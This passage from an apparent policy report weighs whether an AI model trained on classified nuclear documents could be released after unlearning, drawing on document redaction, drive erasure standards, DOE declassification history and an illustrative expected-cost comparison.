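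Suppose a redacted gap could hold any of 8,000 surnames, and only one surname in 1,000 has the right width. Measuring the gap narrows the list to eight, a leak of about 10 bits. A three-digit number would leak much less, because digits have the same width in many fonts. The method therefore works best on short text with few plausible alternatives, and it could not reconstruct a deleted page.

Wellerstein wrote in 2021 that no slip of this kind was known to have helped a country build nuclear weapons, and that building a working weapon takes far more than a few leaked details. This argument supports tolerating occasional errors in documents, but it applies less to weights, because one file could hold details from thousands of reports.

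### Erasing a drive

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until the computer writes something else over them, and engineers call these leftover traces data remanence. The main civilian guide to removing them is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, whose second revision came out in September 2025. It distinguishes three levels of treatment:

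- Clearing replaces the data in every location an ordinary user can reach, which defeats simple recovery software.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory. Methods include a drive's built-in erase command and, for magnetic disks, a strong magnetic field.
- Destroying does the same and leaves the drive unusable, for example by shredding or melting it.

Clearing is similar to suppression in a model, because it stops ordinary users but may not stop an expert. Purging is closer to removal.

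NIST's guide does not govern national security systems. For classified drives, agencies use a stricter manual from the National Security Agency. Under that manual, they must demagnetize hard drives and then physically damage them, or else burn or grind them up. They must reduce solid-state drives, which store data on chips, to particles about two millimeters across.

This is probably more than is needed to make data on an ordinary hard drive unrecoverable. In 1996 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann warned that special microscopes might recover overwritten data from the magnetic disks of the time. Drives later packed data much more densely, and by 2014 NIST's guide said that overwriting data once with zeros typically hinders recovery even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques.

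Destroying a drive can still make sense because drives are cheap. Suppose a replacement costs $200, and losing the secrets on the old drive would do $1 billion of damage. If overwriting fails one time in a million, the expected loss from reusing the drive is $1,000, so it is better to destroy it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rule can require destruction even though overwriting almost certainly works. The laboratory's weights are harder to replace than a drive, although rebuilding a model from cleared documents costs little if those documents already exist.

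Solid-state drives give a stronger reason for caution. They move data between chips automatically and can keep old copies in places the computer cannot address. Michael Wei and colleagues tested several drives in *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) by filling them with recognizable patterns, erasing them, and then reading the chips directly. The built-in erase commands worked when the manufacturer had implemented them correctly, but one drive reported success while all its data remained. Overwriting the whole drive twice usually worked. None of the methods for erasing a single file was reliable.

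That last result is a reason for caution about unlearning, which also tries to remove selected information from a system with no accessible record of where that information is stored. Erasing everything is much easier, because overwriting all the weights with zeros would remove the secrets along with the rest of the model.

### What carries over to weights

An inspector can check a redacted report by comparing it with the original, and a wiped drive by reading every accessible sector to confirm that it contains only zeros. Model weights can't be checked this way because no one knows what value each weight should have once the secrets are removed. Even two models trained without the secrets will differ in almost every weight if they used different random seeds. The exception is a model retrained from scratch without the secrets, which DOE could check by repeating the training.

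Sentences in a document and sectors on a disk are largely independent, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. But a weight that helps a model predict a classified measurement may also help it write code or describe the weather, so an unlearning method cannot simply find the secret weights and set them to zero.

The research on PDFs is the closest parallel to this problem. The software had deleted the secret text, but the position of the remaining text still depended on it. In a neural network, training on a secret can influence every remaining weight, and in more complex ways than changing the width of a gap.

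Redaction also leaves a blank, which unlearned models usually don't. Wellerstein explains in a 2024 article that the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors have disapproved of releasing false information, partly because even an inaccurate figure can narrow the range of possible answers. An unlearned model may give confident wrong numbers, which could narrow the range in the same way.

The error rates from document review do not apply easily to model weights either. A reviewer who misses a page exposes that page, and the next reviewer may catch it. If an unlearning method has only suppressed the secrets, one successful attack could recover many of them. Although readers might already have copied the 515 documents DOE found in 2007, DOE could at least withdraw them from public access, which it could not do with weights that people had downloaded. Secrets are also easier to find with the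 weights, because a user can ask about a weapon directly instead of looking for one page among tens of thousands in the National Archives.

Redaction and wiping both work best when someone separates the secrets in advance, as an author does by putting them in a classified addendum. The owner of a drive can encrypt everything on it from the first day and later destroy the key, which NIST accepts as a form of purging under certain conditions. Destroying the key does not protect data the owner stored before turning on encryption. Similarly, a removable adapter cannot help if the model's weights already mix information from classified and cleared reports.

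## Whether officials would accept the remaining risk

Even a model rebuilt from cleared documents could contain a secret from a misfiled report, so officials would have to accept some risk to release any version of the laboratory's model. They have often accepted risk when declassifying facts. The Atomic Energy Act requires only that publication pose no "undue" risk, and the Department of Energy's seven criteria include benefits to the public and to government programs. In 2000, for example, the department declassified a detail of the first atomic bombs so that photographs and mock-ups could go back on public display, according to its *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001).

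In 1995 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, urged DOE to move from "risk avoidance" to "risk management" by classifying information only if the damage from releasing it clearly outweighed the public benefit and the cost of secrecy. But the committee advised against declassifying documents in bulk because the methods proposed at the time might let secrets out unnoticed, and a file of weights raises a similar concern.

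### How laser fusion became public

Inertial confinement fusion uses lasers or particle beams to compress a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. It might one day generate electricity, but some of the physics also applies to thermonuclear weapons, so the government kept much of the research secret.

That secrecy was becoming harder to maintain by November 1970, when a draft letter in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Laser Classification Panel* (1970) noted "rather extensive work" with lasers abroad and by American scientists outside the commission's program. Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist, had begun filing patents on laser fusion. According to Inverse, this led the government to declassify some of its earlier work. Science News reported the declassification in May 1972 in *Declassification Reveals Progress in Laser Fusion* (1972).

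Important details of the experiments and models stayed secret for two more decades. Meanwhile, researchers in other countries published results that often duplicated secret American ones, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) explains. Edward Teller, a leading figure in developing the hydrogen bomb, sent DOE as many as four letters asking it to release the research. The directors of the weapons laboratories also wanted it released.

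DOE's classification staff also favored more openness. In August 1992 they finished a study which concluded that DOE could declassify a great deal. This was probably the *Classification Policy Study* (1993), which DOE called the first fundamental review of its policy on nuclear weapons information since the 1940s. In November 1993 Hazel O'Leary, who had become Energy Secretary that year, ordered staff to identify records they could release, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records*.

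*Openness* (O'Leary, 1993) announced the first results of what became the Openness Initiative. Its disclosures included 204 secret nuclear tests and the size of the plutonium stock at DOE's production sites. DOE also released 80% of the information on inertial confinement fusion and withheld the 20% that might help another country build nuclear weapons. O'Leary wanted this division to be a benchmark for future releases to scientists. The expected benefits of the fusion release were progress toward a new source of energy and freer exchange with European researchers, who did not face the same restrictions.

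The main release came 16 months after the internal study and 23 years after the commission's draft letter. It may have done some harm. At a 1999 workshop, recorded in the Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness*, Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned that civilian fusion research had made public some data useful for weapons. Many participants shared the concern, although none could name anything released under the Openness Initiative that had directly helped a country get nuclear weapons.

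This history is good evidence that DOE will open a whole subject without being certain of the consequences. But officials knew which facts they were releasing and could hold back the most dangerous fifth. They cannot divide the laboratory's weights this way, so the history is weaker evidence that DOE would declassify the weights.

### Why refusing is safer for an official

When DOE wrongly releases a secret, critics can point to the document and the person who approved it, but outsiders usually cannot tell when DOE keeps something secret for no good reason. The National Academies' *Incentives and Accountability* found that DOE's system rewarded excessive secrecy, and that officials were even more cautious because a mistaken release might be irreversible. It suggested that DOE judge the performance of its staff and contractors partly on openness.

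The penalties also favor secrecy. The Department of Energy can withhold part of a contractor's fee for failing to safeguard classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* also allows the department to impose fines, including for breaches of Part 1045's protection requirements. There appears to be no equivalent fine for a contractor that keeps too much information secret.

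O'Leary's experience shows the political risk. Within days of her announcement, a newspaper columnist compared it to the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1999, during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying, a congressman described her policy as "worse than the Rosenbergs", the couple executed for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Another congressman repeatedly accused her of leaking a warhead design to a magazine. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told the Belfer Center workshop that the magazine's picture was an artist's impression based on public sources, and that nobody in Congress had corrected the accusation. O'Leary had renamed DOE's Office of Classification the Office of Declassification, but Bill Richardson, a later Energy Secretary, dropped the new name in May 1999.

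Some evidence suggests that officials remain cautious. In a review of its guides, the Department of Energy (2022) examined 3,374 topics classified as National Security Information and recommended keeping 12 of them secret for longer and none for a shorter time. However, these topics are not Restricted Data, and their existing time limits may have been reasonable. According to the same review, one person, the Director of the Office of Classification, makes almost all of the department's original classification decisions, so the laboratory's chances may depend heavily on that official's attitude to risk.

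### The Fundamental Classification Policy Review

In February 1995 the Department of Energy asked Albert Narath, a former director of Sandia, to lead a review of everything it classified. The review involved more than 80 senior specialists and took almost two years. The *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. It also proposed ending the born-secret presumption, so that nuclear information would be Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy designated it.

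Narath's group wanted DOE to base classification on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security", which supports the view that declassification does not require proof. But the group also advised officials to "err on the side of protection rather than disclosure" when judging how useful information would be to an adversary, so the laboratory could not expect officials to resolve doubts in its favor.

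DOE carried out most of the technical recommendations. By the end of 2000, when the list had grown to 72, it had fully implemented 45 and approved another 18. Agencies were still discussing five, and DOE had dropped four. The born-secret presumption remained in place. Narath told the 1999 workshop that progress had slowed dramatically since late 1998, partly because of the spying allegations and the discovery of nuclear secrets in declassified archives. He called the response "heavy-handed" but conceded that the balance may have shifted "a bit too far toward openness" after the Cold War.

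Officials also weigh costs when protecting weapon designs. Narath's group had suggested Top Secret status as one way to protect the most sensitive information. The Department of Energy reported that several agencies rejected this in a second review because the extra security would cost too much for the benefit. The agencies instead recommended tighter limits on access to a small part of the information. They were therefore willing to accept some additional risk to save money, but only while the designs stayed secret.

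### Taking information back

Narath's group also asked Congress to let DOE reclassify information that it had declassified by mistake or that had since become more sensitive. The group considered this power essential for overcoming "timidity in the declassification process". Officials would presumably be more willing to approve a release if they could reverse it.

Congress eventually granted a narrower power. In August 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to let the Department of Energy (DOE) return some weapon design information from Formerly Restricted Data to Restricted Data, the stricter category. DOE had moved the information out of Restricted Data to help the military and intelligence agencies do their work. Chu believed it needed better protection than those agencies could provide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some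 Info as “Restricted Data”*. A DOE working group had complained in 1997 that some design information was in the wrong category.

Moving information out of Restricted Data was irreversible until January 2013, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Permits Reclassification of Restricted Data* explains. An amendment that month to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* lets DOE return design information to Restricted Data if the Department of Defense agrees that the original need for sharing it has ended or diminished and that the move would serve national security. The amendment applies only to information that is still classified, so it did not give DOE the broader power that Narath's group had requested.

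The request shows that DOE can come to regret sharing design information even with people who hold clearances. DOE could correct that mistake by tightening the rules on access. But reclassifying the laboratory's weights would do little to protect them once they were public.

### Pressure to use classified data more widely

On November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and equips them with AI. Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026) that the program will use the government's "unique classified datasets" to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He says NNSA's leaders have impressed a "sense of urgency" on the organization.

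The first demonstration was Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would encounter on the way to its target. Engineers designed it with the help of a commercial AI model, built it with 3D-printed parts, and dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May 2026. NNSA (2026) says this approach was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". That comparison covers the whole project, so it does not show how much of the saving came from AI.

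These gains did not require declassifying a model. Williams explains that the commercial model ran on classified computers with no outside connection and that only the government had access to its output. The pressure to move faster is therefore mainly a reason to use more AI inside the classified network. It could even weaken the case for release, since NNSA can get much of what it wants without releasing a model.

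Keeping separate models costs money because the laboratory has to guard the classified version, update it on an isolated network and maintain another version for its university partners. No public estimate of this cost seems to exist. In the 1990s DOE put the direct cost of its entire classification system at nearly $100 million a year, and the National Academies thought the indirect costs were probably several times higher. They described each new classified document as a "mortgage" because DOE would have to pay to protect it and eventually to review it. DOE would have the same expenses with a classified model.

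### A comparison of expected costs

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how officials might weigh such costs against the risk of a leak. Suppose that releasing the model would be worth $20 million a year for the five years it stays useful, or $100 million in total, and that a leaked weapon design would cause a loss of $50 billion. Officials are 90% sure that unlearning has removed the designs. If it has only suppressed them, there is a 5% chance that a foreign government will eventually extract one.

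The overall chance of a leak is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, so the expected loss is $250 million. For a rebuilt model, suppose the chance of a leak is one in 10,000, to allow for a misfiled report. The rebuilt model is worth $80 million because it costs something to prepare and lacks some of the original's knowledge.

| Decision | Value of release | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model classified | $0 | $0 | $0 |
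| Release the unlearned weights | $100 million | $250 million | −$150 million |
| Release a rebuilt model | $80 million | $5 million | $75 million |

Releasing the unlearned weights is better than keeping them secret only if the chance of a leak is below 0.2%. For the chance to be that low, officials would have to be 96% sure that unlearning had worked. They would have to be 99% sure to prefer the unlearned weights to a rebuilt model.

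No one could measure a probability this small directly. Even 1,500 similar releases without a leak would be barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a leak was no higher than 0.2%. Officials would rely on experts' estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Several changes would reverse the result:

- **Less sensitive training data.** If the model had learned only about aging metals and a leak would cost $50 million, release would be worthwhile even if a leak were certain.
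- **Secrets that rivals could soon work out for themselves.** The loss would then be the value of the time they saved. Narath's group accepted that classification can delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it.
- **Knowledge that only the unlearned weights can provide.** If it made them worth over $245 million more than a rebuilt model, they would become the better choice.

Waiting could also be worthwhile. If a perfect test became available after a year, the model would have $80 million of value left and a 90% chance of passing, so waiting would be worth $72 million on average, slightly less than releasing a rebuilt model immediately.

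The $50 billion loss is the weakest figure in the calculation. If a leak contributed to a nuclear attack, the loss could be far greater, and some officials would refuse to put a price on it. The law also lets DOE weigh risks against benefits only for facts, not for the files that contain them. The calculation could help DOE decide how strict to make a guide for testing models, but it could not by itself justify releasing the weights.

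### Outcomes short of full release

DOE could give the weights a lower classification level, as agencies do with other information. In 2012, for instance, the State Department expected some nuclear weapons topics to be "downgraded, classified for shorter durations, or declassified", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Some Nuclear Weapons-Related Info to be Declassified*. More government staff could then use the model, although the uncleared university partners still could not. The laboratory would have to show that the most sensitive facts were gone, but an error would do less damage than if the weights were declassified, because the file would stay on protected computers and DOE could withdraw it.

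Releasing the weights only to cleared users is easier to arrange. The U.S. Code already lets DOE share Restricted Data with military personnel and defense contractors who need it for their work. The President can also authorize sharing with allies, but may let data be exchanged to improve another country's weapon designs only if that country has already made substantial progress on its own. People outside government can hold Restricted Data under an access permit if they follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees*, which covers facility approval and secure storage.

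The laboratory could therefore help a few university researchers get clearances and let them use the full model at an approved site. They would keep all the improvement from the weapons reports, and nobody would have to prove that unlearning had worked. Reviewers would need to check anything the researchers wanted to publish, but they could read a paper or a table of results line by line. This would suit a small project much better than a large one with students from many countries.

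DOE could also declassify some of the underlying facts, as it did for laser fusion. Narath's group distinguished military plans, which an adversary can obtain only through a leak or espionage, from facts of nature, which skilled researchers can discover independently. How metals age is a fact of nature, so secrecy may not protect it for long if ordinary experiments can reveal it. Measurements from nuclear explosions are much harder to reproduce, so DOE would have good reason to keep them secret.

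The laboratory would have to propose specific facts about metals and explain the benefits of releasing them. DOE took 16 months to get from its internal study to the fusion announcement, and five of the policy review's recommendations were still pending almost four years after the final report. The laboratory's current model might be obsolete before DOE reached a decision, but the laboratory could still use the released facts to train every later model it wanted to share.
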